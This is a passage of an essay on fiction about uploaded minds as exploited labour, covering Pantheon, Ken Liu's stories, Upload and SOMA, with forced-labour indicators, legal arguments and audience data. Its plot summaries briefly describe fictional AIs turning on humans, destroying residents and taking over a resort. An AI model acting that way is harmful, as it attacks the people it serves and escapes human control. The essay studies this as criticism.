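The indicator for withheld wages is hard to score. The uploads apparently work for nothing, but the indicator concerns employers who hold back pay so that a worker will stay, and neither company needs to do that. Nor do they need threats, confiscated passports or debts, which are ways of holding somebody who could otherwise leave, so those indicators are not met at all. An inspector who simply counted indicators might therefore rate Chanda's case as less severe than that of a farm worker whose boss has taken his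 passport, even though Chanda has far less chance of getting away.

Sedex's *Understanding the indicators of forced labour* cautions companies that an indicator calls for investigation but doesn't always mean there is forced labour. So the ticks in the table don't prove forced labour.

Kim's case is the most doubtful of the three, because he signed up. It looks stronger under the ILO's revised 2025 guidance. According to Intertek's *The ILO’s 2025 Forced Labour Indicator Update*, the eleven indicators are the same, but deception now covers unclear terms and changes to a contract as well as false promises at recruitment. Kim agreed to a scan that might preserve him, but it is hard to believe that he also agreed to work indefinitely with most of his mind missing while his family thought he was gone.

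Even Chanda, whose case seems much plainer, fits the 1930 convention awkwardly. The convention requires both a threatened penalty and a worker who has not offered himself voluntarily. Chanda meets the second condition because he never agreed to the work. The first is harder to establish, since nobody in the loop threatens him and the reset comes whether he works well or badly. An inspector who interviewed him at his desk would find a man who thought he had a normal job. A lawyer could reply that Prasad had him scanned as a punishment and that the work continues that punishment. That seems right, but the convention was written for workers who knew what would happen if they refused.

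### When the uploads become weapons

*Pantheon* depicts forced labour more directly than *SOMA*, but soon moves on to what the uploads do with their freedom. Kim and Chanda are both off their employers' servers by the end of the third of sixteen episodes, and Lowell escaped before the story began.

Chanda burns down Prasad's house and kills him and his family. Telltale TV's *Pantheon Season 1 Episode 4 Review* (2022) called the revenge "brutal" but referred to uploads with "understandable grievances". Two episodes later, Ready Steady Cut's *‘Pantheon’ Season 1, Episode 6 Recap* (2022) described him as having moved into villain territory. By then Chanda has sent the blueprints for uploading to institutes around the world, hoping to bring about more uploads like himself, and governments have begun an arms race. When Lowell decides to make the technology public, Chanda fires a missile at her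 servers.

Her recorded message survives her. In it, she tells humanity, "We are you," and then adds, "if you could burn a building to the ground all by yourself". This is an odd way to ask for sympathy, because she wants people to recognise uploads as human but also gives them a reason to be afraid.

From late in the first season, states are the main users of uploads, and they recruit spies, soldiers and scientists. Silverstein told Eric Molinsky, who interviewed him and Ken Liu in 2025 for the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, that the writers thought any government would need a volunteer. Recruiting volunteers is better than kidnapping people, but the consent of some volunteers looks doubtful. Han Ping, one of China's uploads, had been a political prisoner and had taken part in his warden's scheme to earn virtual gold in online games, so he may not have had much choice when the state holding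 him wanted a volunteer.

The governments also hide the flaw from their recruits. An upload's mind deteriorates as it uses processing power, so every mission does permanent damage. The recruits volunteered without knowing this, much like workers sent to strip asbestos by an employer who didn't tell them what it was.

Some uploads come to resent how they are used. Farhad Karimi, Iran's upload, falls in love with his British counterpart, Olivia Evans, and tells her, "They have convinced us that we need to fight for them."

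The worst exploiter of uploads in the second season is Holstrom, himself an upload, whom Pope's circle revives from his frozen brain. Holstrom kills Zhong Shuchun, a Chinese upload, and uses her code to make an upgrade that slows decay in other uploads. He gives it to Chanda and Han Ping, who follow him partly because they need it. Meanwhile, the American government releases Safe Surf, a program that hunts and deletes uploads. It kills Olivia, and later becomes conscious and turns on humans.

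The uploads are still victims after they become powerful. What Prasad did to Chanda was just as wrong after Chanda had learned to start fires. That wrong gave Chanda a claim against Prasad, and perhaps against the technicians, but not against Prasad's family or Lowell. Olivia can break into government networks, but Safe Surf still kills her. But the uploads' power does weaken the complaint about labour, because forced labour requires somebody who can compel the worker. For most of the second season, the uploads have more to fear from deletion, or from each other, than from an employer.

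Herring's *What happens when tech outpaces ethics* traces both the exploitation of uploads and their power to the fact that they think far faster than embodied humans. Their speed first gives greedy corporations a reason to enslave them. Later, uploads have to slow down their speech so that humans can follow it, and people who remain in their bodies are left behind. After a jump of 20 years, billions of people have willingly uploaded and live in regulated data centres. Pope, who once owned uploads, now leads a group that bombs those centres. A viewer who remembers this part best may think of uploads as a rival species and hardly remember Chanda's desk.

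### Ken Liu's stories

The labour complaint was already present in Liu's story "The Gods Will Not Be Chained", part of which an actress reads on Molinsky's podcast. Maddie and her mother confront Dr. Waxman, a scientist at Logorhythms, and Maddie accuses him of wanting her father to go on making money for the company after he died: "You wanted to keep your top engineer as an algorithm."

Waxman's account is much more detailed than the descriptions of Kim's work in the series summaries. The company tried to copy only the patterns it thought were related to circuit design. Its lawyers wrote a memo saying this was allowed because the know-how belonged to the company, not to David. The algorithm worked faster than he ever had and never got tired. But it made strange mistakes, so the engineers loaded in more and more of his mind until the mistakes stopped. Then it began to make odd network connections,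 which the engineers took for research, though David was actually looking for his family.

The engineers left out David's language on purpose, hoping to avoid whatever made him a person, which is why he writes in emojis. The company had built a worker who could not complain, and it took the absence of complaints as a sign that nothing was wrong. This was useless as a safeguard, because a mind that suffers without words would have sent the engineers much the same signals as one that doesn't suffer.

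The story and the series differ on consent. In the series, Kim agrees to the scan. In the story, Waxman talks of the time "before I made the decision", as though it had been his to make. The series has memory wipes, while Waxman describes a man whom the company only partly copied. Both methods keep the worker from knowing what he has lost. The partial copy fails because the skill the company wanted turned out to be inseparable from the person.

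The later stories move away from employers. The second, "The Gods Will Not Be Slain", has more action, and hawleybenjamin1 (2025), in *Day 523*, found its battles between uploads vaguer and more realistic than the show's. In "Staying Behind", a dying woman refuses to upload, and when she can no longer resist, her husband has a company called Everlasting, Inc. upload her anyway. A week after he joins her, the children get an email in which she says she is ecstatic and asks them to come too.

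Her son does not believe the message is from his mother. He may be wrong, but he has good reason not to treat it as consent. She clearly refused to be uploaded, and the only evidence that she has changed her mind comes from the upload itself. The man who overrode her refusal did so because he loved her, and nobody forces her to work. Liu's stories therefore include someone who is uploaded without consent but not made to work. *Pantheon* largely leaves this case out, as none of the characters in "Staying Behind" appear in it.

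### What Liu and Silverstein said they intended

In *Myths from the Machine, with Ken Liu*, Liu told borealism that the series is "both more and less" than the seven stories behind it and he considers it an excellent adaptation. Asked about emotion as a fuel for problem solving, he talked about the pleasure people take in making a thing well. That is a kinder view of Kim's restored emotions than the plot suggests, since Logorhythms wanted him to feel that pleasure in order to raise output.

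He described his uploading stories to Molinsky mainly in terms of abundance. Bits are much cheaper than atoms, so a simulated world could give everybody practically unlimited resources, which the physical world can't. He also wondered about two issues that are related to labour but not directly about it: whether the technology would create more inequality, and what would happen to rights and democracy if uploads came to outnumber physical humans.

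Liu also does not write to persuade. In ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom*, he said that he deliberately writes fiction "with very little messaging in the sense of propaganda" and counts it as a success when readers find opposite views in the same work. He was speaking of his fiction in general, but the scene with Waxman seems to fit that description. Maddie and her mother win the argument, yet Waxman hides his face in his hands and gives his reasons, and a reader could feel some pity for him.

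Silverstein said his subject was death. He joked to the network that he was making "Rainbow Mirror", a more hopeful counterpart to *Black Mirror* that would explore both the wish fulfilment and the horror of getting a dead relative back. When the series first came out, he said in AWN's *‘Pantheon’ Proves Animation Belongs Right Alongside Live-Action Drama* that it "examines this topic through the lens of family", which he hadn't seen done before. He told Molinsky that the audience should look at the surgery scene because it shows how a destructive scan would go.

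None of these remarks presents *Pantheon* as a story about labour abuse. The phrase "enslaved algorithms", which describes the early uploads well, is the Freethink journalist's, not Silverstein's. A writer can put more into a story than he mentions in interviews, and the loop is too carefully worked out to be an accident. But the one time Silverstein talked to Freethink about jobs, he brought up a tax on machines, an idea from the second season. He was worried about people who would lose their jobs to automation.

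## Upload: residents owned by the company that hosts them

Horizen, the company that runs the digital resort in *Upload*, mainly wants its residents' fees, whereas Alliance Telecom wants Vinod Chanda's work. For most of the series, the law doesn't let Horizen's residents work. Employing the dead becomes an issue only in the third season, when a group of rich men see it as a way to get rid of living employees.

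### Who pays for Lakeview

In 2033, Nathan Brown, a 27-year-old programmer, is taken to hospital after his self-driving car hits a parked truck. He can have an operation and risk dying, or let Horizen scan him for Lakeview, its luxury afterlife. His girlfriend, Ingrid Kannerman, who is paying, tells him to "just sign the thing, okay?" Bhargava notes in *Upload*, a scholarly chapter named after the series, that neither Nathan nor his mother seems convinced. Nathan accepts the terms, and the scan destroys his head. By the fifth episode, his cousin has told him that he wasn't dying.

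Ingrid holds the account, as living partners and parents usually do, so Nathan spends her money whenever he wants something extra. The food in his fridge is free, but the coffee he prefers is an in-app purchase. Horizen's staff control much of the rest of his life. Nora Antony, the customer service worker whom Lakeview calls his "angel", can put him to sleep by sliding a stylus, and her boss can watch residents even when they have switched on privacy mode.

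Residents with little money become "2 Gigs", named after their monthly allowance of two gigabytes of data. They get no angel, a view they can't change and only the first five pages of a book. Thinking uses up data, and when it runs out they freeze until somebody pays. If a 2 Gig's allowance lasted three days, she would get 36 days of conscious life a year, and about ten years would pass outside for each year she experienced. She wouldn't feel the freezes, but her grandchildren would seem to her to grow up in a couple of years.

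Nora defends the fees by telling Nathan that Horizen could not keep improving its technology without them: "it's called capitalism". She has a point, because an upload needs a computer and somebody has to pay for it. But a hospital can bill a patient's girlfriend without letting her decide when he dies, so the need for payment doesn't explain why the person who pays for Nathan should also be able to delete him.

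Ingrid uses this power, threatening to delete Nathan's account in the third episode and considering freezing him in the seventh. In the eighth, his mother takes him, stored on a hard drive, to look for an afterlife the family can afford, and Ingrid protests that "he's my property". Carrie Vaughn's review in Lightspeed's *Media Review* (2020) says he exists only as long as Ingrid allows it. He eventually leaves her by borrowing money from a friend and moving down to the 2 Gigs, where he loses most of his waking life.

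Even growing up requires someone else's approval. Dylan, a boy who died on a school trip, has spent six years in a 12-year-old's body and has no say in whether he ages. Bhargava blames his family's lack of money, while Lightspeed says his parents want to remember him as he was.

### From a ban on work to a job at Workload

When Nathan says in the first season that he wishes he could keep working, Nora reminds him, "you're not allowed." Uploads can't vote either, and the second season's plot depends on this. Freeyond, a free afterlife based on code that Nathan wrote, has one site each in New York and Los Angeles but hundreds in swing states such as Pennsylvania and Florida. According to Inverse's *Upload Season 2's ending, explained*, wealthy conservatives expect poor people there to upload and lose the right to vote.

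TheWrap's *‘Upload’ Season 3 Recap* explains that Freeyond actually kills the people who sign up. Digital Trends' *Upload season 3’s ending, explained* says the target is 10,000 voters and that Nathan and Nora stop the killing partway through.

The plotters want the votes to pass HR 32255, a bill that would let uploads work. tvacute's *Upload Season 3 Episodes 5 and 6* says the billionaire David Choak and his associates hope for workers who are cheaper than the living and have no unions. Its account of the election is muddled, because it says Freeyond kills people who would have voted for Choak's own party, but other outlets support its account of the motive. TheWrap says Choak and Ingrid's father planned to fire employees and replace them with uploads, and Punch Drunk Critics compares the bill's reduced rate of pay to what companies pay prisoners.

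On its own, HR 32255 would give uploads a freedom that Nathan has wanted since the first season, because they could earn money and pay for their own hosting. But they would remain the property of the companies that host them. An upload with a job could not sue for unpaid wages or take his skills to a competitor, and his employer might be a business partner of the people who could delete him. The living workers he replaced would also be worse off, and some of their neighbours would have died so that the bill could pass.

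The ban doesn't protect uploads from bad employers either. Nathan's friend Luke, a former soldier, lives in Lakeview at the government's expense until it stops funding veterans. He then secretly takes a phone sales job in the Grey Market, Lakeview's black market, and somebody kidnaps him for a while. Nathan has by now moved into a cloned body but is legally dead, and Punch Drunk Critics notes that the only job he can get is picking up rubbish in the street.

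The third season ends with a court case over the Freeyond deaths. Lock (2023) writes in *Upload Season 3 Ending Explained* that the families win, whereas Digital Trends describes a settlement with sealed records. Each family gets $1 million. The uploads get nothing, because the lawyer represented only the families and the law still doesn't recognise uploads as people.

Horizen then renames itself Betta and advertises a fresh start, keeping the old company to hold its lawsuits. Betta offers a service called Workload, where residents do clerical jobs. In the second episode of the last season, Luke and a copy of Nathan work there. Show Snob's *Upload season 4, episode 2 recap* calls the job mind-numbing but adds that it brings in some money, which the copy is saving for his honeymoon. In the same episode, Tinsley, who joined Horizen as a temp, reaches for free donuts and is uploaded without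 consent.

### Nathan's duplicate and the last four episodes

Tinsley creates the copy through a mistake at work. When Nathan leaves Lakeview for his new body, she thinks she has accidentally deleted him, so she restores a backup. The backup is a month or two old, so the copy doesn't remember breaking up with Ingrid. Greg Daniels, the series' creator, says in The A.V. Club's *Greg Daniels on how Upload ties into The Office* that the copy "thinks he's the original".

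Duplicates are illegal in the series. Asked whether Horizen would now have a lot of deleting to do, Daniels said in TV Insider's *‘Upload’ Showrunner Greg Daniels Answers Burning Questions & Teases Season 4 Hopes* that the company intends to comply with the "no duplicate law" if it can. A limit on copying would hinder an employer who wanted to run a thousand copies of one obedient clerk, but it doesn't protect the duplicates themselves. They have no rights, and the cheapest way to obey the law is to destroy them. At the end of the third season, somebody is killing the duplicates in Lakeview, according to Digital Trends.

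Horizen seizes both Nathans because they are technically company property, according to The Cinemaholic's *Upload Season 4 Ending Explained*. One of them, later revealed to be the copy, phones to say the other is gone. But the original is still alive in a secret facility, where Horizen is experimenting on him. Soap Central's *What happens to Nathan in Upload Season 4?* says the company uploads him repeatedly. He breaks out and rejoins Nora, but the experiments have ruined his body and he dies in the finale.

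The copy does better, moving into a body of his own, becoming famous with Ingrid and expecting a baby with her. Roughly a year earlier in the story, Horizen had arrested the original for living outside Lakeview in the same way. The newsletter review *Upload’s final season is an unbelievable disappointment* complains that the series never really explains how the law has changed.

Most of the finale is about a different conflict. Lakeview's virtual staff, who look alike and are all called A.I. Guy, have been putting the residents ahead of revenue, so Horizen replaces them with a version from its corporate floor. The replacement absorbs paying residents and throws the 2 Gigs into a data stream that destroys them. Horizen then decides to wipe Lakeview, including its residents. Luke dies trying to stop the replacement, but the original A.I. Guys defeat it and take over the resort.

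### Marinotti and Lubin's legal argument

João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin, legal scholars at Indiana University, used *Upload* to argue that today's copyright and contract law could bring back a kind of servitude. They published a short version of the argument, *Law, Artificial Intelligence, and Science Fiction*, on the legal news site JURIST in May 2021, and the full article, *The Law of the Upload*, in 2024.

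The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a human created it. In 2020, a court in Shenzhen held that stories written by a program called Dreamwriter were original enough for copyright, but it gave the rights to Tencent, the technology company that created the program. Similarly, Horizen owns everything Lakeview's residents produce, including their golf shots, pranks and prose.

A resident can't bargain for better terms because he is not a legal person. He can't make a contract, own property or sue when Horizen breaks its own terms. Either the company or the account holder can delete him. Marinotti and Lubin conclude that uploads may have to perform "endless intellectual labor" for fear of deletion, with no legal remedy.

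Nathan accepted this position when he agreed to Horizen's terms of service on a hospital gurney. This was a contract of adhesion, which the stronger side writes and the weaker side can only accept or refuse. In California, unequal bargaining power does not make one unenforceable unless its terms are also substantively unconscionable (overly harsh or one-sided). Marinotti and Lubin think Nathan's terms would be enforceable, because courts that don't regard an upload as a person would not regard his mistreatment as harsh to anyone.

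| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Only a human can be an author | Existing US practice |
| An upload is not a human or a legal person | The series |
| The host company owns what uploads create | The series, with some support from the Shenzhen ruling |
| An upload can't contract, own or sue | Follows if he is not a legal person |
| Nathan's terms of service would stand in California | Doubtful under existing law |
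| The owner may delete an upload | Follows if he is only data |
| Somebody makes uploads work by threatening deletion | A prediction |

The argument depends mostly on the second step. The Copyright Office's rule excludes machines, but nobody has asked a court whether a copy of a human mind counts as a machine. American courts may well say that it does. In 2012 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit on behalf of SeaWorld's orcas, holding that the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans slavery and involuntary servitude, applies only to humans. Nathan would have a better case than the orcas, since he used to be a citizen and can tell the judge so, but he would first have to get a court to hear him.

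The copyright step is weaker than it looks, because American law gives nobody the copyright in a work with no human author. A rival could therefore copy Nathan's golf shots as freely as Horizen could. Horizen could still profit from them by controlling the servers, but the Copyright Office's rule wouldn't help it do so. Losing the copyright isn't a sign of servitude either, since an American employer normally owns what its staff write on the job, and those staff can resign.

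Marinotti and Lubin also treat the contract too hastily. Nathan was alive and a legal person when he signed, and California courts assess unconscionability as of the time of signing. A term under which a frightened man in hospital gives up his property, his right to sue and his standing as a person seems extremely one-sided. The harder problem would come afterwards, when he could not bring the case himself and his family might not be able to afford to.

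Marinotti and Lubin predict forced labour from what the uploads' legal position allows. Only the first season existed when they wrote, and in it Horizen wants Nathan to buy things. The third season partly supports their prediction, since Choak does see uploads as cheap labour. But it also raises a problem, because Choak would hardly need to kill thousands of people to pass a bill if Horizen could already make its residents work for nothing. Perhaps the ban on uploads working covers Horizen as well, or perhaps other companies won't use uploads until doing so is legal. Either way, the ban, which Marinotti and Lubin list among the uploads' disadvantages, also stops employers from using them.

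Marinotti and Lubin's best prediction is their warning that people who pursue a new digital right whatever the consequences may lose older rights. They are responding to campaigners in the fourth episode who demand that everybody should be able to upload, which they say amounts to demanding entry to "a labor camp and retail shop for consciousnesses". In the first season, poor people were already queuing for Freeyond's free afterlife. Ten months after the article, the second season revealed that they would lose their votes if they accepted it.

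Giving uploads only a few rights might not be enough. IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded* considers a law that bans harmful changes to uploads but denies them personhood, and compares this to the protection livestock get. HR 32255 would give uploads even less, letting them work without protecting them from anything.

### Captive customers and captive workers

Nathan's first problem is that he is a customer who can't leave. He needs hosting to stay awake, only one person he knows can afford good hosting, and she wants him to love her. This dependence is serious, but people who rely on a relative to pay for their medicine are in much the same position, and nobody is making them work. Free hosting from a trustworthy provider would solve his problem.

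Horizen could still treat a resident as data even if his bills were paid for ever or he never worked. In the second season, the company uses a cyberattack as an excuse to cut back uploads' privacy rights and search their minds and dreams, hoping to sell what it finds. Luke's dreams about Aleesha, his angel, end up on the internet. Residents would need legal rights against the company to prevent this.

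A resident who lies in bed all day is still a good customer as long as someone pays, but a captive worker who does nothing wastes his owner's electricity. This is why Horizen saves money by freezing the 2 Gigs when their money runs out, while *Pantheon*'s Alliance makes money by speeding Chanda up, which gives him far more time to work.

Workload combines the two, since the company that arranges Luke's job also charges him for hosting and can take back a pay rise by raising his fees. If it paid him $2,000 a month and charged him $2,000 for hosting, he would be working for nothing, though his payslip would look normal. Mining companies once did something similar by paying workers in tokens that only the company store accepted. Luke's arrangement comes close to debt bondage, an indicator of forced labour that none of *Pantheon*'s three uploads meets.

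The series shows something milder. The copy of Nathan earns enough to save for a honeymoon, and unlike Chanda, he knows where he is and whom he works for. The job is dull, but it is hard to call it forced labour without knowing what happens to a resident who turns it down. If refusing only means going without a honeymoon, it is an ordinary bad job, but if it means freezing, he is working under a threat that no living employee faces.

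A.I. Guy, an artificial intelligence rather than an upload, does nearly every job at the Lakeview resort and becomes more human each season. His face comes from Boris Netherlands, a living actor who got $1,200 for a scan and nothing more. Daniels compared this story to the dispute over AI in the 2023 actors' strike. If A.I. Guy can suffer, he may be a clearer case of exploited digital labour than Nathan, but the bill in Congress is only about the dead.

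### What Daniels wanted, and what the jokes do

Daniels thought of the idea in 1989, when he was writing for *Saturday Night Live* and kept passing shops that advertised CD players. He wondered what else could be digitised and thought of people. In Oller's interview, *Creator Greg Daniels wanted to build his own 'Harry Potter world'*, he said he later found more comedy in a big technology company "trying to charge you all the time". He named income inequality as the subject and compared Lakeview to American healthcare, where many people can't afford the excellent machines. He also drew on his daughter's request for 99 cents to put a television in her igloo in the online game Club Penguin, according to Silicon Hills News' *Amy Webb and Greg Daniels Discuss the Amazon Prime TV Series Upload*.

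All of this is about customers. Daniels did raise labour in 2023, when he told The A.V. Club that one of the third season's big questions was whether digital people would "be allowed to take jobs from real people". This worry about living workers is fair, and the plot supports it, but a viewer who shares it might want to keep uploads out of work rather than see them treated better at work.

Daniels told the Silicon Hills News audience, "I'm looking at the funny side of it," and the comedy explains Horizen's business model efficiently. In the first season's finale, Nora tells Nathan she loves him, and he can't answer because his data has run out. Ingrid then buys him an extra gigabyte, and he is so upset that he uses it all on a single word. The joke depends on viewers understanding that Horizen charges him for having feelings. According to CGMagazine's *Upload Season 4 Review*, the sharpest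 laughs come from this kind of clash between company procedure and human need.

But a comedy also has to revive its hero for the next episode. Once Nathan unfreezes, viewers have little reason to think about the 2 Gig down the hall who stays frozen. Francisco's *Upload Season 2 review* praises the first season for being resonant "without the uneasy tensions" of shows with a more important reputation, but a story about owning people might be expected to cause unease. The Workload jokes are funny because the dead have the same boring jobs as the living, so viewers may well end up thinking about office work rather than digital minds.

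CGMagazine's reviewer enjoyed the ending and recommended it, which makes it hard to dismiss as a fan's disappointment the review's conclusion that the series "never fully explored" corporate control, data or the ethics of synthetic life. Four episodes left little time to resolve a conspiracy, a labour law and the existence of two Nathans, but the writers also used that time for a wedding, a honeymoon and an A.I. uprising. Soap Central's *Upload Season 4 ending explained* asks why millions of people are still in Lakeview if moving into a new body works.

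The newsletter review criticizes the A.I. Guys' victory most strongly, interpreting it as a claim that the cure for corporate greed is a more empathetic machine. The A.I. Guys seem likely to treat residents better than Horizen did, but the residents didn't choose them, and the 2 Gigs will still have no court to go to if the new managers change their minds about them.

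## Who watched and played, and what they wrote

*Upload* probably reached the most people of the three works, while *SOMA* has the best sales records. *Pantheon* was missing from streaming services in most countries for almost two years. The published figures are for copies, minutes and chart places, so estimating the number of people from any of them takes some guesswork.

### A million copies of SOMA

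Frictional Games' *SOMA* sold 92,000 copies in its first ten days, including preorders, according to 80 Level's *SOMA Sells 92,000 copies in 10 Days*. The studio reported total sales of a bit over 250,000 in Game Developer's *SOMA 6 Months Later* and a bit over 450,000 in its own post *SOMA – One Year Later*. In early 2021 it announced that the game had sold more than a million copies, according to Bloody Disgusting's *Frictional Reflects on ‘Amnesia’*. That figure covers only PC, and Destructoid's *SOMA sold a million copies on PC* quotes the studio as saying that console sales would bring the total to "quite a lot more".

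Some people who bought the game never questioned Brandon Wan. Six months after release, it was selling about 125 copies on an ordinary day. At that rate, the total would have risen by about 23,000 over the next six months, but it rose by about 200,000. Discounts and the Humble Monthly bundle, a subscription that gave members a set of games each month, presumably explain most of the difference, and somebody who subscribed for another game may never have opened this one. Brandon's scene also comes about halfway through, so players who gave up early never met him. On the other hand, sales figures leave out people who know the story only from YouTube videos.

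If a different American adult had bought each of the million PC copies, the buyers would make up less than 0.4% of the country's roughly 265 million adults. Many buyers live in other countries, so the actual share is smaller.

People who played SOMA tended to like it. After a year, 95% of its user reviews on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, were positive, and Frictional found that complaints were almost always about the monsters. The studio also quoted a player who had asked for a refund and was upset by a scene in which "I have to hurt an innocent robot to progress". Steam normally refunds only games played for less than two hours, so this player probably never reached Brandon. The note shows concern for a machine that seems to be in pain, but Frictional chose it because it was flattering, and it has nothing to do with labour.

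Frictional credits word of mouth for the game's long life. The Nocturnal Rambler's *SOMA 10th Anniversary Retrospective* (2025) fits that explanation, since the blogger was still recommending the game to friends and family.

### Upload's 441 million minutes

The best public viewing figure for *Upload* covers a single week. According to Adweek's *Week of March 7 Nielsen Streaming Ratings*, Americans watched 441 million minutes of the series in the week of 7 March 2022. It ranked eighth among streaming originals, while the historical drama *The Last Kingdom* came first with more than three times as many minutes. The second season premiered on 11 March, according to Fandom's list of premieres, so the new episodes were available for only three days of that week.

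Nielsen's *Top 10* ranks programmes by the minutes that people aged two and over spend watching them. Adweek's figure includes both seasons but only viewing on television sets in the United States, so it misses laptops, phones and every other country. How many people it represents depends on how much each of them watched. At 30 minutes an episode, the possibilities are far apart:

| If every viewer that week watched | Number of viewers |
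|---|---|
| One episode | 14.7 million |
| All seven episodes of the second season | 2.1 million |
| All seventeen episodes | 0.9 million |

The true figure is probably a few million, or around 1% of Americans. The series ran for four seasons over five years, so the number who have ever seen an episode must be larger, perhaps several times larger.

Amazon and Greg Daniels, the creator of *Upload*, have called the series popular without giving viewing figures. In TV Insider's *‘Upload’ Receives Season 3 Renewal from Amazon Studios*, an Amazon executive calls it "one of the most watched comedy originals on Prime Video". By October 2023 Daniels was telling Collider that it was the service's most-viewed half-hour show, and Hoffman's *Upload Creator Optimistic Prime Video Series Will Get Fourth Season* repeats the remark. Amazon was announcing a third season and Daniels was hoping for a fourth,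 so both had reasons to make it sound like a hit. Their claims may well be true, but Prime Video's most-viewed half-hour show could still have a small audience compared with the service's dramas. A review of the last season, *Prime Video's Sharp Sci-Fi Satire Series Fails in Its Final Episodes*, described it as overshadowed by the service's bigger releases.

### Pantheon's two missing years

*Pantheon* started on AMC+ on 1 September 2022. Four months later AMC cancelled it and took the first season off the service, although the second was already finished. According to Cartoon Brew (2023), AMC was in financial trouble and writing off programmes, and had earmarked $300 million to $400 million for what it called "strategic programming assessments". Animation Magazine's *AMC’s ‘Pantheon’ Now Streaming on Netflix* reports that the series also disappeared from HIDIVE, an anime service AMC owns.

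AMC cut several live-action shows in the same round, so its cancellation of Pantheon doesn't prove that nobody was watching. But AMC would probably have kept a big hit.

The first season returned on Netflix in November 2024. The second had been on Prime Video in Australia and New Zealand since October 2023, but viewers elsewhere had to wait until Netflix released it on 21 February 2025. Moore writes in *‘Pantheon’ Season 2 to Stream For The First Time on Netflix* that fans in other countries relied on "more questionable sources" until then. Official viewing figures don't count these viewers, who could be a large share of the early audience because the series had a devoted following and no legal outlet in those countries.

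*Pantheon* did not become a mass success on Netflix. Neither season had made the service's Top 10 by 5 March 2025, according to Cancelled Sci Fi's *Cancellation Watch* (2025). The Independent's *Netflix is about to add a hidden gem* called it "little-seen" and reported that fans were hailing it as a masterpiece. *Sci-Fi Fans Urge Netflix Users to Stream This Animated Sleeper Hit* described some of those fans campaigning for it online.

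Netflix's usual measure, the "view", would be hard to convert into a number of people anyway. Netflix's *What We Watched the Second Half of 2024* (2025) defines a view as total hours watched divided by running time. If eight people each watch a different episode of an eight-episode season and then stop, they add up to about one view, the same as one person who watches the whole season. What's on Netflix's *Is Netflix Facing a Major Season 2 Crisis?* points out that Netflix doesn't share how the hours are spread across a season, so outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

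Americans could stream *Pantheon* legally on AMC+ or HIDIVE in the last months of 2022, and then on Netflix from late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. Hardly anyone in the US can have discovered it through a legal stream in 2023, so it is unlikely to have caused any change in opinion about digital minds that year.

### Identity, grief and corporations in the reviews

Critics mostly presented *Pantheon* as a story about what a person is. The Hollywood Handle's *‘Pantheon’ Review* (2022) opens by asking what makes someone human, and Paste's *Man, Machine, or God?* says the show raises questions about "what it means to be human, alive, or whole". The summary of reviews on Rotten Tomatoes calls the first season a "sophisticated treatise on consciousness and mortality". Gizmodo begins with the family's grief and Maddie's hope of getting her father back. In *Pantheon Review*, Berman (2022)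 recommended the show to *TIME* readers as the year's wildest tech thriller.

Corporate power is easier to find in what people wrote about *Upload*. Inverse praised the show's "impressively clever anti-corporate satire" and noted that one of the richest companies in the world was paying for it. But a viewer can enjoy jokes about greedy companies without thinking of the residents as workers, especially since Horizen overcharges them for most of the series.

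Early reviews of *Pantheon* are weak evidence of whether critics noticed its labour theme, because critics try not to give away the plot. Gizmodo's reviewer had seen four episodes, enough to include Vinod Chanda's twelve days at his desk, but promised readers no spoilers. Tallerico, reviewing the same four episodes for RogerEbert.com, only hinted, asking how people could use uploaded consciousness "in nefarious ways". The company secretly running its dead employee is one of the best surprises in those episodes, so a critic who leaves it out may have missed the point about labour or may just have been avoiding a spoiler.

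The Verge's review, published on 6 September 2022, was headlined *AMC Plus’ Pantheon is a haunting hyperproductivity nightmare*, which suggested overwork. Its reviewer, Pulliam-Moore, had previously covered labour for io9 and Gizmodo, so he was probably readier than most to notice a man writing 80 pages in 12 seconds. "Hyperproductivity" also describes what many living office workers complain about, so a reader could take the headline as a comment on their own job. The Freethink journalist who wrote of "enslaved algorithms" was more explicit about who the victims are.

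### Who calls it slavery

The plainest statements come from two student essays at the University of British Columbia. In *Pantheon: Authenticity, Perception, and Embodiment*, Allie Demetrick calls Maddie's father, David Kim, "a digital slave to a large tech company". She describes the uploads as a workforce that never sleeps and needs no pay, and thinks the company's talk of innovation and immortality hides its pursuit of control and profit. She also says he was uploaded without his consent. That fits Ken Liu's story better than the series, where he agrees to the scan, but it shows how strongly she felt that he had not agreed to what followed.

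Most of Demetrick's essay, though, draws on Immanuel Kant on perception, Walter Benjamin on how copying a work of art destroys its "aura", and Bill Brown on the difference between people and things. When a classmate asked whether the series was mainly a critique of capitalist control, she replied that one of its main points was "more about identity". Two other commenters had never heard of *Pantheon*. The discussion moved on to John Lennon's voice on a new Beatles song, Carrie Fisher's appearance in a *Star Wars* film after her death, and an app that makes talking avatars of dead relatives. These examples all concern who owns a dead person's likeness, which is close to the question of who owns an upload, but none of them involves anyone who can be overworked.

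The other essay, on UBC Blogs, responds to Demetrick's using *Upload*. It argues that the residents are not human, because they lack control over their lives and cannot count on dying, but that they are conscious and have thoughts and feelings. It describes capitalists' treatment of such minds as objects to exploit as "digital slavery". I think this combination of views is useful because it shows that a viewer can see uploads as victims without accepting them as people like us. In Bostrom and Shulman's account, too, a digital mind doesn't have to be human to be wronged.

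Hot Set's *Tune In Or Tune Out* comes close to the opposite conclusion about *Pantheon*. Its reviewer, who had seen all sixteen episodes and knew that David's company had uploaded him, still complains that the series "sidesteps key sci-fi questions of who gets left behind or exploited". The reviewer's example is the physical labour needed to keep the servers running. That is a fair question that most stories about digital paradises ignore, but it concerns living technicians. The reviewer seems not to have considered Chanda's loop or David's years of work for Logorhythms exploitation worth mentioning, and says the series is really examining loss, fear and love.

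So two people can watch the same company run the same dead engineer, and one sees a slave while the other says the series avoids exploitation. The plot doesn't show which view is more typical of viewers. The two essays are also not independent support for the slavery reading, since the second student was replying to the first, apparently for the same course.

### Salisbury on SOMA and personal identity

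*SOMA* is useful to philosophers because the player lives through one of their standard puzzles, the fission case, in which one person splits into two and both remember being the original. In 2018, Jenelle Salisbury, then a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, used the game to explain the puzzle on the American Philosophical Association's blog.

Salisbury knew that one Simon would be left behind when the ARK launched, and she still badly wanted to be the one who escaped. She argues that the Simon left behind would have no good reason to wish he had been the one on the ARK, because either way one copy would be on the ARK and one on the sea floor, and each would remember pressing the button. The wish makes sense for the player, who watches from outside and can follow only one copy, but real life has no such player.

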